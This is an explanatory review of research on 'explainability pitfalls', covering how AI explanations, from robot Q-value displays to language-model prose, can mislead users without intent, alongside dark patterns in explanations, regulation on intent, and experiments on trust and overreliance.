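# Explainability pitfalls: how AI explanations mislead users without deceptive intent

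## What an explainability pitfall is and how it differs from a dark pattern

An explainability pitfall is a harmful effect that an AI system's explanation has on the user even though nobody intended to mislead them. Ehsan and Riedl introduced the term in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) for a kind of harm that they thought had no name. They work in explainable AI (XAI), which tries to give people understandable reasons for what an AI system does. Much of the field's work aims to produce better explanations, but Ehsan and Riedl asked how an explanation can affect its reader even when its designer acted in good faith.

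### Explanations, trust and reliance

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI explanation as one that shows why or how a system produced a particular output from a particular input. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. A feature-importance explanation scores how much each input, such as the applicant's income, debts and years in the job, weighed in the prediction. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been above $3,000. Modern models tend to be too complex for anyone to read directly, so developers often run a second algorithm that probes the model and generates an explanation of its behaviour.

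Builders of AI systems have wanted such explanations since at least the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN included an explanation component. Martens and colleagues list five purposes: winning acceptance for the system, justifying individual decisions, exposing faulty reasoning while the system is running, improving the model, and helping everyone involved learn over time. These purposes can conflict. An explanation that wins acceptance may not help a user catch a mistake, and it does harm if it leads the user to accept a bad output.

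"Acceptance" also combines two things that researchers measure separately. Trust is a user's attitude to a system, which researchers usually measure with ratings or rankings. Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice, measured by whether she follows it. She overrelies when she follows wrong advice and underrelies when she rejects right advice. A doctor may rate a diagnostic tool highly and still overrule it, or dislike it and approve everything it suggests, so a study that collects only ratings cannot establish what people would have done. Experiments have found that explanations can increase overreliance, though designers don't add them for that purpose.

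A faithful explanation correctly describes how the system reached its output, whereas a merely plausible one sounds right to the reader. Martens and colleagues describe an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model never used it. The applicant cannot tell, because employment stability is the sort of thing a bank would consider. Faithful explanations can also mislead. In the study from which Ehsan and Riedl drew their concept, a robot displayed actual numbers from its decision process, and viewers who could not interpret them took them as a sign of intelligence.

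### The definition

Ehsan and Riedl define explainability pitfalls as unanticipated and unintended negative effects that follow from an AI explanation. These effects may lead users to act against their own interests, lead them to align their decisions with a third party, or exploit their heuristics, the mental shortcuts that people use in place of careful analysis. Ehsan and Riedl's examples are misplaced trust, misjudging what the AI can do, and relying too heavily on certain forms of explanation. These examples are milder than the harms, because a user who misplaces her trust has not yet acted against her interests.

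The same three harms could equally describe deliberate manipulation, and some readers have interpreted them that way. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) cite the 2021 paper for almost exactly this list in a passage on dark patterns. Ehsan and Riedl wanted to separate their concept from dark patterns because those are intentional tricks.

### The deliberate kind

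Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for a user interface carefully crafted to trick users into doing things, without their interests in mind. In *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) asked what such tricks would look like in an explanation. They started from a conflict of interest. The law may oblige a company to explain its algorithm, but the algorithm is often part of the company's business, and an honest account might damage its reputation or lose it a competitive advantage. Such a company can give an explanation that satisfies the law and serves its own interests. Colin Gray and colleagues had already sorted interface dark patterns into five categories, and Chromik and colleagues found an equivalent for each.

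| Category | What the designer does | Example from Chromik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts the user's attempt to get an explanation or take control | A navigation system offers to choose the route and gives only the answers "Not now" and "OK" |
| Obstruction | Makes the explanation hard to find or understand | A recommender answers "why this?" with pages of technical prose about its classifier |
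| Sneaking | Hides another purpose inside the explanation | A map application justifies a route by the shops along it |
| Interface interference | Favours the settings that the provider prefers | A financial robo-adviser preselects "hide explanations" when the user signs up |
| Forced action | Demands something before giving the explanation | A shop reveals the reasons for a recommendation only after the user has placed an order |

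Chromik and colleagues devised these examples to provoke discussion, so the table is not evidence of how often companies do such things. They also ran into a problem with machine-learning models, which may have hundreds of input variables. If the designer explains all of them, she produces the long, unreadable text described in the obstruction row. If she explains only some, her selection may bias the reader's picture of the system, which Chromik and colleagues also count as a dark pattern. A designer with no bad motive can therefore produce a screen that looks the same as a deliberately deceptive one.

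### The argument from intent

Ehsan and Riedl say the major difference between a dark pattern and an explainability pitfall is that only the dark pattern has people acting in bad faith behind it. They chose the metaphor of a pitfall to suggest a danger that people fail to recognise, whether through lack of information, lack of understanding or oversight. Unlike someone who sets a trap on purpose, designers who create a pitfall by accident discover it only after people have used the explanation and behaved in ways the designers did not expect. The users may never discover it.

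"Explainability Pitfalls: Beyond Dark Patterns in Explainable AI" defines a pitfall as a negative effect, but also says that a pitfall's existence doesn't guarantee harm, and that not enough is known yet to predict when, how or why a given explanation will trigger one. This uses the word in two senses, because a pitfall that has had no effect is only a hazard. The metaphor fits the hazard better, since a hole in the ground is there whether or not anyone falls in. The ambiguity matters in practice because experimenters can count effects but will struggle to show that a hazard exists before it has hurt somebody.

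An explainability pitfall becomes a dark pattern when somebody exploits it deliberately. For example, somebody who knows that incomprehensible numbers impress people can show them manipulated numbers to win their trust. The user might see no difference between the two.

### What changed between 2021 and 2024

In *Explainability pitfalls*, their revision of the argument for the journal *Patterns*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) add that "explanations themselves are not the pitfalls". Adding an explanation changes the situation designers work in, and the new situation may contain pitfalls. This leans towards the hazard reading and guards against the conclusion that it is safest to explain nothing.

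In a second addition to the 2024 wording, Ehsan and Riedl write that intent can also emerge from perverse incentives, such as putting a product's growth and adoption ahead of responsible stewardship. Suppose a team tries out twenty explanation layouts and keeps whichever brings the most sign-ups, with no intention of tricking anyone. If that layout misleads users, it would be a pitfall under the 2021 wording but looks like a dark pattern under the 2024 wording. Ehsan and Riedl don't apply the new rule consistently, because later in the same article they describe the same incentive, adoption at all costs, as something that may induce pitfalls.

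The examples also changed, from "over (or under) estimating" what the AI can do in 2021 to only overestimating it in 2024. These are examples, so underestimation is not ruled out, but someone who reads only the later version could think pitfalls are just a problem of excessive trust. Martens and colleagues describe a case of too little trust. A credit officer receives the twenty most important features with scores he cannot interpret. He believes only income matters, so he distrusts the model and ignores predictions that would have improved the bank's lending. Nobody intended that outcome either, so there seems to be no good reason to exclude his case from explainability pitfalls.

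### Does intent draw a usable line?

A company's intent makes no difference to the person reading its explanation. An applicant who gives up on page two of a jargon-filled text is equally uninformed whether the company wanted her to give up or let an engineer write it without meaning to confuse her.

Intent is also hard to observe. Greene and colleagues imagine that a firm's model rejects a job applicant, Sally. An XAI algorithm generates several counterfactuals, each of which would have got her an interview: learn Python, take an MBA at a top business school, or gain three more years of experience. If the firm sells advertising next to its explanations, and business schools pay more per click than Python courses, it has a reason to show Sally the MBA. Yet the explanation is true of the model, and a firm with no advertisers might have chosen it too. In a simulation with a German credit data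 set, a lender that favoured counterfactuals containing expensive keywords raised its projected yearly revenue from about $4.5 million to $9.4 million. These figures rest on assumed click prices in an imagined market and are not a forecast, but they show that a firm could have a strong financial motive that no single explanation would reveal.

The word "unanticipated" causes a different problem, because it depends on who is anticipating the effect and when. Ehsan and Riedl published their warning about numbers in 2021, so a designer who shows raw numbers to lay users in 2026 could have known the risk. If she has read the warning and shows them anyway, without wanting to deceive anyone, the effect is not a pitfall, because she anticipated it, or a dark pattern, because nobody intended it. Neither concept therefore covers a known flaw that is left unfixed without intent to deceive.

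### How the law treats intent

Lawmakers have had to deal with that gap. Under regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, an interface is a dark pattern if it has "the effect of substantially subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The designer's intent is only a factor to consider. If a business did not mean to subvert users' choices but knows that its interface does so and does not fix it, the interface "is still a dark pattern". The regulations are less clear about a business that neither intended the effect nor knew of it. Read literally, the definition covers that case, but the clause about knowledge would then be redundant.

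The California Privacy Protection Agency's enforcement staff put it more bluntly in *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024), a nonbinding advisory: "Dark patterns are about effect, not intent." The rules cover only how businesses handle privacy requests and obtain consent to use personal data, and their sanction is that consent obtained through a dark pattern does not count. They do not regulate AI explanations as such.

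The European Union's AI Act is more directly relevant, and its position on intent is more mixed. Article 5(1)(a), as reproduced in the law blog Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal methods or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must therefore be purposeful, but the distortion need not be. The European Commission's first proposal covered only intended distortion, and lawmakers added the effect later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, the online text of a paragraph from the Act's preamble, states that a company need not have intended significant harm, provided that the harm results from the manipulative practice. Even "purposefully" can be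 read broadly. The law firm Freshfields reads the Commission's guidelines as covering techniques that "objectively aim to" influence people, and as treating misleading information as deceptive if it has the effect of deceiving.

Most pitfalls would still escape the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that two conditions must both be met: the technique must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. When a viewer thinks too highly of a robot, neither condition is met. The guidelines also exempt a provider whose system produces misleading information through hallucination, if the provider has told users that this can happen. Under the recital, it may not be possible to assume intent when the distortion results from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee. Whether the ban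 applies therefore depends a good deal on what a company could have known, which is closer to a test of negligence than of bad faith.

In both versions of their paper, Ehsan and Riedl warn that readers may mistake the lack of intent for an excuse, and they argue that designers still face a high bar of accountability. They are right, since people can be at fault for harm they did not intend. In the 2024 version, they add that without the term "explainability pitfall", researchers would have to call every harmful explanation a dark pattern or speak of unintentional dark patterns, a phrase Ehsan and Riedl consider "oxymoronic". The phrase is contradictory only under Brignull's definition, which includes trickery, whereas unintentional dark patterns are an ordinary legal category in California.

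The better argument for a separate term is that the two problems need different practical remedies. A regulator can order a designer who deliberately deceives users to stop, because he knows what he is doing. An honest designer given the same order would first have to watch people use her explanations to find out which ones mislead them.

### How the idea has widened

Other researchers have since carried the term well beyond robots and numbers. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, apply it to AI tools that correct language learners' work. Such feedback arrives instantly, looks personal and can be wrong, and the learner is the person least equipped to notice. The authors, who work at Oxford University Press and the Oxford Internet Institute, are building a benchmark called L2-Bench, part of which judges feedback on six dimensions:

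- **Diagnostic accuracy.** A wrong past tense may come from not knowing the verb form, from misreading the context or from overlooking agreement, and each calls for different teaching.
- **Awareness of appropriacy.** A job application can be free of grammatical errors and still far too informal.
- **Causes of error.** Good feedback suggests why the mistake happened, for instance because the learner carried over word order from a first language.
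- **Prioritisation.** A learner who gets every error back at once cannot tell which ones matter.
- **Guidance for improvement.** Telling a learner that a paragraph has three agreement errors and asking her to find them teaches more than correcting them for her.
- **Support for self-regulation.** The learner should come to set goals and check her own work instead of waiting for the tool.

Knight and colleagues derive five patterns of failure from these dimensions and a preliminary evaluation of leading AI models: over-correction, vague feedback, a focus on grammar at the expense of communication, cultural mismatch, and bias or inconsistency. They report no scores, so how often any model fails in these ways is unknown. The benchmark also covers only single exchanges, which they call a major limitation because many harms emerge over longer conversations.

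The concept changed between Ehsan and Riedl's work and that of Knight and colleagues two years later. An XAI explanation accounts for the system's own output, whereas a language tutor's explanation accounts for the learner's mistake. The tutor's explanation therefore has to be right about the language, and its faithfulness to the model's inner workings hardly matters. Knight and colleagues also write that the flawed explanations "constitute" what one might view as pitfalls, although Ehsan and Riedl had said that explanations themselves are not the pitfalls. One of the failures Knight and colleagues list, the word "Incorrect" on its own, is not an explanation.

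Martens and colleagues sort the same harms by what is wrong with the explanation, which may be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. For example, the approximate version of SHAP, a popular feature-importance method, is unstable because it may return different sets of important features for the same applicant when run with different random seeds. The counterfactual about an income of $3,000 is revealing because it gives away the bank's threshold. They trace seven harms to such defects: wrong decisions, failure to adopt useful AI, breaches of privacy, leaks of trade secrets, manipulation, unfair treatment, and money spent on explanations that nobody wanted. Their list includes both intended and unintended causes. In their cherry-picking example, a bank deliberately hides the fact that a change of gender alone would have reversed its decision.

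Sorting by defect has an advantage over sorting by intent because a tester can find instability by running the method twice, before any user sees the result. This qualifies Ehsan and Riedl's claim that pitfalls become detectable only after use, since the cause can sometimes be found earlier. But Martens and colleagues use invented cases to illustrate how defects lead to harm, and do not measure whether they do. They also define incoherence partly as being too complex or unclear for the user, so it depends on who the user is. A table of SHAP values that baffles a loan applicant may be clear to the data scientist who built the model.

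## The robot study and other research on how people perceive explanations

The idea of explainability pitfalls grew out of an experiment with robots on an imaginary planet. In an earlier project, people with technical knowledge of computing seemed to judge a system's explanations differently from people without it. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, therefore suggested giving two such groups the same explanations and comparing their reactions. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) report the resulting robot study in *The Who in XAI*, first released as a preprint in 2021.

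### The experiment

Participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped in a protective dome. To survive, they needed robots to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava and bring back food. They could not control the robots, only watch six videos of three robots succeeding and failing. All three made identical moves, and the researchers asked participants to pay special attention to the one thing that differed, the text each robot displayed as it went:

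- **The reasoning robot** gave reasons in everyday English, such as having to wait for a break between the boulders.
- **The announcing robot** stated its action and nothing more, for example "I will stand still."
- **The numerical robot** displayed five numbers without saying what they were.

One group was 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at a large American university. They had sat exams on reinforcement learning, the method behind the robots, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The other was 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who said they knew nothing about programming or AI. On a five-question test, the students averaged 4.73 and the workers 0.91.

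After the videos, participants ranked the robots from first to third, without ties, on five qualities: how understandable the explanations were, how confident they were in the robot's ability to do its task, how intelligent it was, how friendly it was, and how willing they would be to give it a second chance after a failure. They had to justify each ranking in writing.

### What Q-values reveal

The numbers were Q-values. A Q-value is a learning agent's estimate of the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. The agent keeps a table of these estimates, corrects them during training, and afterwards picks whichever action has the highest value. Suppose a robot at the edge of the boulder field has these five options:

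| Action | Q-value |
|---|---|
| Move left | 1.3 |
| Move right | 2.1 |
| Move forward | −9.0 |
| Move back | −0.4 |
| Stand still | 2.4 |

The robot will stand still. Someone who can read the table can also see that moving right was a close second and that moving forward would be much worse, but she can't see why. The −9.0 could come from a boulder in the way, lava further on, or bad luck during training that left the estimate wrong.

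The reason is missing because training never stores it. Suppose the robot's table gives standing still a value of 2.0. The robot then stands still, receives no immediate reward, and ends up in a situation where the best option is worth 4. If it counts future reward at 90 per cent, this experience suggests a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If it moves its estimate a quarter of the way there, the new value is 2.0 + 0.25 × (3.6 − 2.0) = 2.4. The table now stores 2.4 but not what made the next situation good.

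Participants had less information than this. The numerical robot labelled its options only from 0 to 4 and gave their values to eight decimal places. A small minority of the students worked out that each line was an action and that the robot took the one with the highest value. Even fewer guessed that the values were related to reward.

Ehsan and colleagues generated the reasoning robot's sentences with a translation model trained on human explanations, not from the Q-values. The model produces what a person might say while making the same move, so the sentences were plausible but not faithful. Of the three robots, only the numerical one showed any part of how it had chosen its move.

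### How participants ranked the robots

With both groups and all five qualities pooled, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as great for the reasoning robot as for the announcing one, and 2.66 times as great for the announcing robot as for the numerical one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The results varied widely by quality. Among the students, the reasoning robot's odds were about 4 times the announcing robot's for confidence and about 345 times for friendliness. The groups also differed, as the table shows. "Level" in the table means the researchers detected no significant difference.

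| Quality | AI students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers | Reasons and announcements level, numbers last |
| Confidence | Reasons first, the other two level | Reasons and announcements level, numbers last |
| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then announcements | All three level |
| Friendliness | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers |
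| Second chance | Reasons first, the other two level | Reasons and announcements level, numbers last |

Intelligence was the only quality on which the students ranked numbers above announcements (p = 0.011, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in ninety tries), even though they found the numbers harder to understand. Ehsan and colleagues consider this the most striking result.

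Part of the students' apparent faith in numbers could, however, be a low opinion of the robot that only announced its actions. In a ranking with three places, one robot can rise because another falls. The students did not rank the numerical robot significantly higher for intelligence than the workers did (p = 0.178), but they did rank the announcing robot significantly lower (p = 0.031). One student complained that it "gave no explanation", which is fair, since a robot that displays "I will move right" while moving right gives viewers only information they can already see.

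The workers showed no significant preference on intelligence. A separate regression in the paper's appendix does put the reasoning robot ahead, but again finds no significant difference between numbers and announcements (p = 0.58). Ehsan and colleagues point out that the workers ranked announcements above numbers on every other quality, so something may have raised the numerical robot's ranking on intelligence. That is a reasonable clue, but the claim that the workers had "unwarranted faith in numbers" rests mainly on their written comments.

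### Two shortcuts to the same conclusion

The comments suggest that the groups had different reasons. Many students took numbers as a sign of logic, reasoning that numbers must come from a formula, that a formula means method, and that method means intelligence. Some said they could not follow the numbers but expected to use them later to find faults. One wanted, as an engineer, to fix things, and said that numbers, unlike language, were concrete and objective.

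Some of the workers took incomprehensibility as a sign of intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity. The workers also used the announcing robot in a way its designers had not planned. Its statements matched its movements, which reassured the workers that nothing had gone wrong.

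Ehsan and colleagues interpret both routes as heuristics and explain them with dual-process theory, which holds that people think in two ways: a fast, automatic way that relies on shortcuts and a slow, deliberate one. On this account, the students' shortcut came from years of working with algorithms, where the assumption that numbers mean something had usually been correct. The workers lacked the training to analyse the numbers slowly even if they wanted to.

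This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Ehsan and colleagues didn't time the judgements or put anyone under pressure to see whether the effect grew. Their evidence about fast thinking comes from justifications that participants wrote afterwards because the survey required them, and people asked to defend a hunch may invent reasons they never had. The researchers also don't report how many participants gave each kind of reason, so it isn't clear how common either shortcut was.

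Some of the students' beliefs were correct. The numerical robot had an algorithm, and it gave higher numbers to moves it estimated were better. One student said that the numbers, if understood, would be the most useful output for debugging. This is sensible, since a developer with a labelled table could at least see which choices were close. The mistaken beliefs were that the other two robots lacked an algorithm and that Q-values could explain where an estimate came from.

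### What the rankings can support

The study measured perceptions, and no participant had to decide whether to follow a robot's advice, so it provides no evidence about reliance. Ehsan and Riedl nevertheless describe its result as "over-reliance on numbers" when they use it as the case study for their new concept. They also write that they had not expected incomprehensible numbers to increase trust. Of the qualities measured, confidence was the closest to trust. Students placed the numerical robot level with the announcing one on confidence, while workers placed it last. The study also had no silent robot, so it can't establish whether numbers raised anyone's trust above what it would have been with no explanation.

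The ban on ties was also a problem because participants who correctly thought the robots equally intelligent could not record that view. They had to rank the robots anyway and then justify a difference they did not believe in. The rankings also didn't show whether a participant thought the second-place robot was nearly as good as the first or much worse.

The researchers also could not randomly assign people to have studied AI or not. They matched the groups on age and education, but as Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge, students at one university and paid online workers may differ in other ways, including how much they already use AI. Background may also matter less among people whose backgrounds are more alike. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) reports a test with 149 people who used a system that flags inappropriate comments and explains its decisions. Of the many characteristics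 measured, only age and openness, a personality trait, were related to how well people actually understood the system. These results are compatible with the robot study, which deliberately compared two extremes, but they give little reason to think a designer could predict someone's reaction from a detailed profile.

The size of the workers' group is also uncertain. VentureBeat, a technology news site that covered the preprint, reported 53 workers, while the 2024 paper reports 83. The ranking statistics are the same in both versions to the third decimal place, and none of the comments in the 2024 paper comes from a worker numbered above 53. Adding thirty people would almost certainly have changed at least some of the statistics, so the published figures probably describe the smaller group. The study's "experts" were third-year students who ranked videos, but VentureBeat's headline warned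 that even experts rely too readily on AI explanations.

The biggest gap in the analysis concerns the reasoning robot, which participants preferred. All three robots made the same moves, so nobody had grounds for thinking one more capable than another. Preferring the reasoning robot for friendliness or understandability is reasonable, since those are largely qualities of the text. But the students also ranked it first for intelligence, for confidence in its ability and for deserving a second chance. These preferences came from wording that did not describe how the robot had decided. Participants felt that it included them in its thought process, enjoyed its jokes, credited it with emotional intelligence and wanted it to succeed.

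Ehsan and colleagues treat this mainly as a success. They call the reasoning robot the "clear winner" and recommend its style for people without AI training, though they say it would not help anyone debug a robot. But Ehsan and Riedl list misjudging what an AI can do as one possible effect of a pitfall, and by that standard the friendly sentences are at least as good an example as the numbers. The friendly sentences may well be more worrying, because many designers would want to copy them.

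### Explanations with nothing in them

If wording alone can persuade people, an explanation might not need any content. Social psychologists studied this long before AI researchers did. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked people at a photocopier whether they could go first. When the experimenter had five pages, 60 per cent of people agreed to a bare request and 94 per cent agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier, 93 per cent agreed. Langer and colleagues called such empty information "placebic".

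Ehsan and Riedl cite this work for the idea that people accept explanations without conscious attention if nothing demands effort from them. But in the other half of the experiment, when the experimenter had twenty pages to copy, the empty reason did no better than no reason (24 per cent agreed in both cases), while saying they were in a rush raised agreement to 42 per cent. People seem to have listened more carefully once the favour was more of an inconvenience, so we can't assume from this result that a doctor or a loan officer would accept an empty explanation of a serious decision.

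Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, later repeated the photocopier set-up and found that fewer people agreed when the reason was within the asker's control (such as not wanting to wait) than when it was not, so they must have taken in the reason. A 2024 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, counts 1,514 citations of the original paper and criticises researchers in applied fields for still citing it without scepticism.

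Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype food recommender, which gave one group real explanations, another placebic explanations and the third none. Placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. But with only about ten people in each group, the experimenters could have detected only a large difference, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds work equally well.

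In other experiments, bad explanations have backfired. Papenmeier, in a master's thesis at the University of Twente, found that nonsensical explanations can reduce trust in a classifier, and that good explanations did not make people trust an inaccurate one. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge with an AI's help whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. These results need not contradict Eiband and colleagues, because a nonsensical explanation may clash with what the user can see or hear for herself, while an empty one gives her nothing to object to. Papenmeier also found that people's reported trust did not match their behaviour, which is a problem for every study that relies on ratings.

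### Professionals, longer explanations and better prose

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied working data scientists, whereas the robot study's students had studied AI but did not work with it. They observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools to look for problems in models, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that faith in numbers could explain why data scientists put too much trust in SHAP, the feature-importance method, but Kaur's participants may also have trusted its labelled charts because they came from an established tool with a good reputation. Her study is still better evidence than the robot study that technical training does not protect people against trusting explanations too much, because its participants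 were professionals doing something close to their normal work.

*Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reviews these problems and sorts them into two groups. The first covers effects on users, such as misplaced trust, overreliance, misinterpretation, frustration and high mental effort. The second covers problems in the design of explanations, including distracting interfaces, ambiguity, too much information, and explanations that users can't act on. Many of the design problems look like causes of the effects on users. Too much information, for instance, can produce mental effort and frustration. In the robot study, the unlabelled numbers would count as a design problem, and the viewers' inflated opinion of the robot as an effect on users.

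An experiment by the same researchers shows how hard it can be to tell a pitfall from a success. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people descriptions of the data behind various AI systems, in either a summary or a detailed version. The detailed version scored higher for perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred it although it took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure, which hides details until the user asks for them, did not reliably reduce the effort, though participants felt they learned more with it.

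In the conference paper, Anik and Bunt conclude that designers should embrace detail instead of minimising it. In the review, written for a workshop at the same conference, they interpret the same results more cautiously. Mental effort was only moderate even with the detailed version (3.5 on a seven-point scale), so they don't count it as a pitfall. They worry that people may have felt they understood more than they did, especially because participants skipped parts of the detailed text. They had tried to test understanding by asking participants to list each system's strengths and weaknesses, but the answers were hard to grade because people drew different, equally defensible conclusions from the same information. Because the study lacked a good measure of actual understanding, its results are consistent with both interpretations.

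Language models have since made it easy to add fluent prose to any chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from five XAI methods, with and without an explanation that a language model had written from the chart. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, and people with the least experience of XAI gained the most. The study was preregistered and the gain appeared in all seven scenarios, so the effect on ratings is better supported than any finding from the robot study.

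Truss and colleagues take the result as a sign that language models can make XAI useful to non-experts. Their statistical analysis suggests that trust rose because people felt they understood more, although they note that their design did not allow them to manipulate that feeling separately or measure understanding objectively. They also did not test whether people became better at telling a good model from a bad one. If the text made people trust both kinds more, those with the least experience would be most at risk of trusting a bad model, because their ratings rose the most.

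## Experiments on whether explanations lead people to follow wrong advice

Truss and colleagues collected only ratings. To find out whether people would act on bad advice, an experimenter has to give them advice that is sometimes wrong and record whether they follow it.

### How experimenters measure reliance

The experimenter chooses cases with known answers, arranges for the AI to be wrong on some, and shows explanations to only some of the participants. She then compares how often each group follows the AI when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. A helpful explanation should raise at least one of these rates without lowering the other. If people accept more right advice and also more wrong advice, by about as much, the explanation has persuaded them without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

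The share of correct decisions can hide people's tendency to follow wrong advice. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their results, even if they understand the case no better.

### A worked example

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 listings with the help of verdicts from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, and half also saw its explanations. The researchers picked a pool of listings on which the model was right exactly three quarters of the time.

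People who saw reasons followed right advice 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent for those who didn't (p = 0.007). They overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent for those who didn't see reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515).

These rates convert directly into correct decisions because the task had only two possible answers. Anyone who overrode a wrong verdict necessarily chose the right one, whereas with three options she could have rejected one wrong answer and picked another. If the AI is right a share *a* of the time, then:

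correct decisions = *a* × (rate of following right advice) + (1 − *a*) × (rate of overriding wrong advice)

When *a* is 0.75, the formula gives 62.4 per cent without reasons and 65.4 per cent with them, which matches the accuracy that Mishra and colleagues recorded. If the AI were right 70 per cent of the time, the same rates would give 60.9 per cent without reasons (0.7 × 69.9 + 0.3 × 40.0) and 63.5 per cent with them (0.7 × 74.6 + 0.3 × 37.7).

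| How often the AI is right | Correct decisions without reasons | Correct decisions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62.4% | 65.4% |
| 70% | 60.9% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 49.0% | 48.8% |

The reasons add 4.7 points when the AI is right and subtract 2.3 points when it is wrong. If *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, these effects cancel out when 4.7*a* = 2.3(1 − *a*), or when *a* is about a third. If the AI were right less often than that, the reasons would do more harm than good.

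That break-even point is uncertain because it depends on the 2.3-point fall in overriding. The confidence interval is compatible with a fall to roughly 32 per cent or a rise to roughly 44. At 32 per cent, the AI would have to be right almost two thirds of the time before the reasons helped. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a bad AI the way they treated this one. They might if they never learned the outcomes, but a car dealer who kept losing money would presumably notice that the advice was bad.

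The reasons did not significantly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Participants who saw no reasons followed right advice 9.9 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 12.3 points for those who saw reasons (p = 0.387). Both groups were right less often than the 75 per cent they would have achieved by agreeing with every verdict.

The same experiment showed persuasion more clearly. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them led participants to follow right advice more often (80.0 per cent of the time, up from 70.8) and to override wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent, down from 37.5). The AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that its advice was right. Participants'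 overall accuracy on these listings still rose by 3.8 points.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Two years later, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking an answer easier than solving the task.

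Both results make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. A line drawn through a maze is easy to check, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Reasons for thinking a car is overpriced are much harder to check, because the buyer would need to know the market, and a buyer who did would have little need for the AI. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have similarly argued that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer. Mishra and colleagues think this may explain their results, since the reasons described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave people no further evidence about the car.

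### What language models' explanations do

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, often at length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. In one set of experiments, 179 participants saw long explanations for some answers, short explanations for others, and only a statement of the model's confidence for the rest. People were more confident in answers that came with longer explanations.

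The extra text did not make participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who can't tell a randomly chosen right answer from a randomly chosen wrong one will have more confidence in the right one half the time. Participants did so 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with the bare statements, which is no real difference. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored about 75 to 78 per cent on the same measure, so they contained useful information that was missing from the explanations. However, Steyvers and colleagues mainly measured confidence, which is closer to trust than to reliance, and the models they tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old.

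In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI assistant that was wrong half the time, and measured how often people agreed with the answers. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links to sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent. When an explanation accompanied the links, agreement with wrong answers was 76.9 per cent.

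It isn't clear that people used the sources as evidence, since 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. Kim and colleagues also noticed that people agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 per cent) than when it was consistent (83.3 per cent). But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not introduced the contradictions deliberately, so the difference may be partly due to other features of those three questions.

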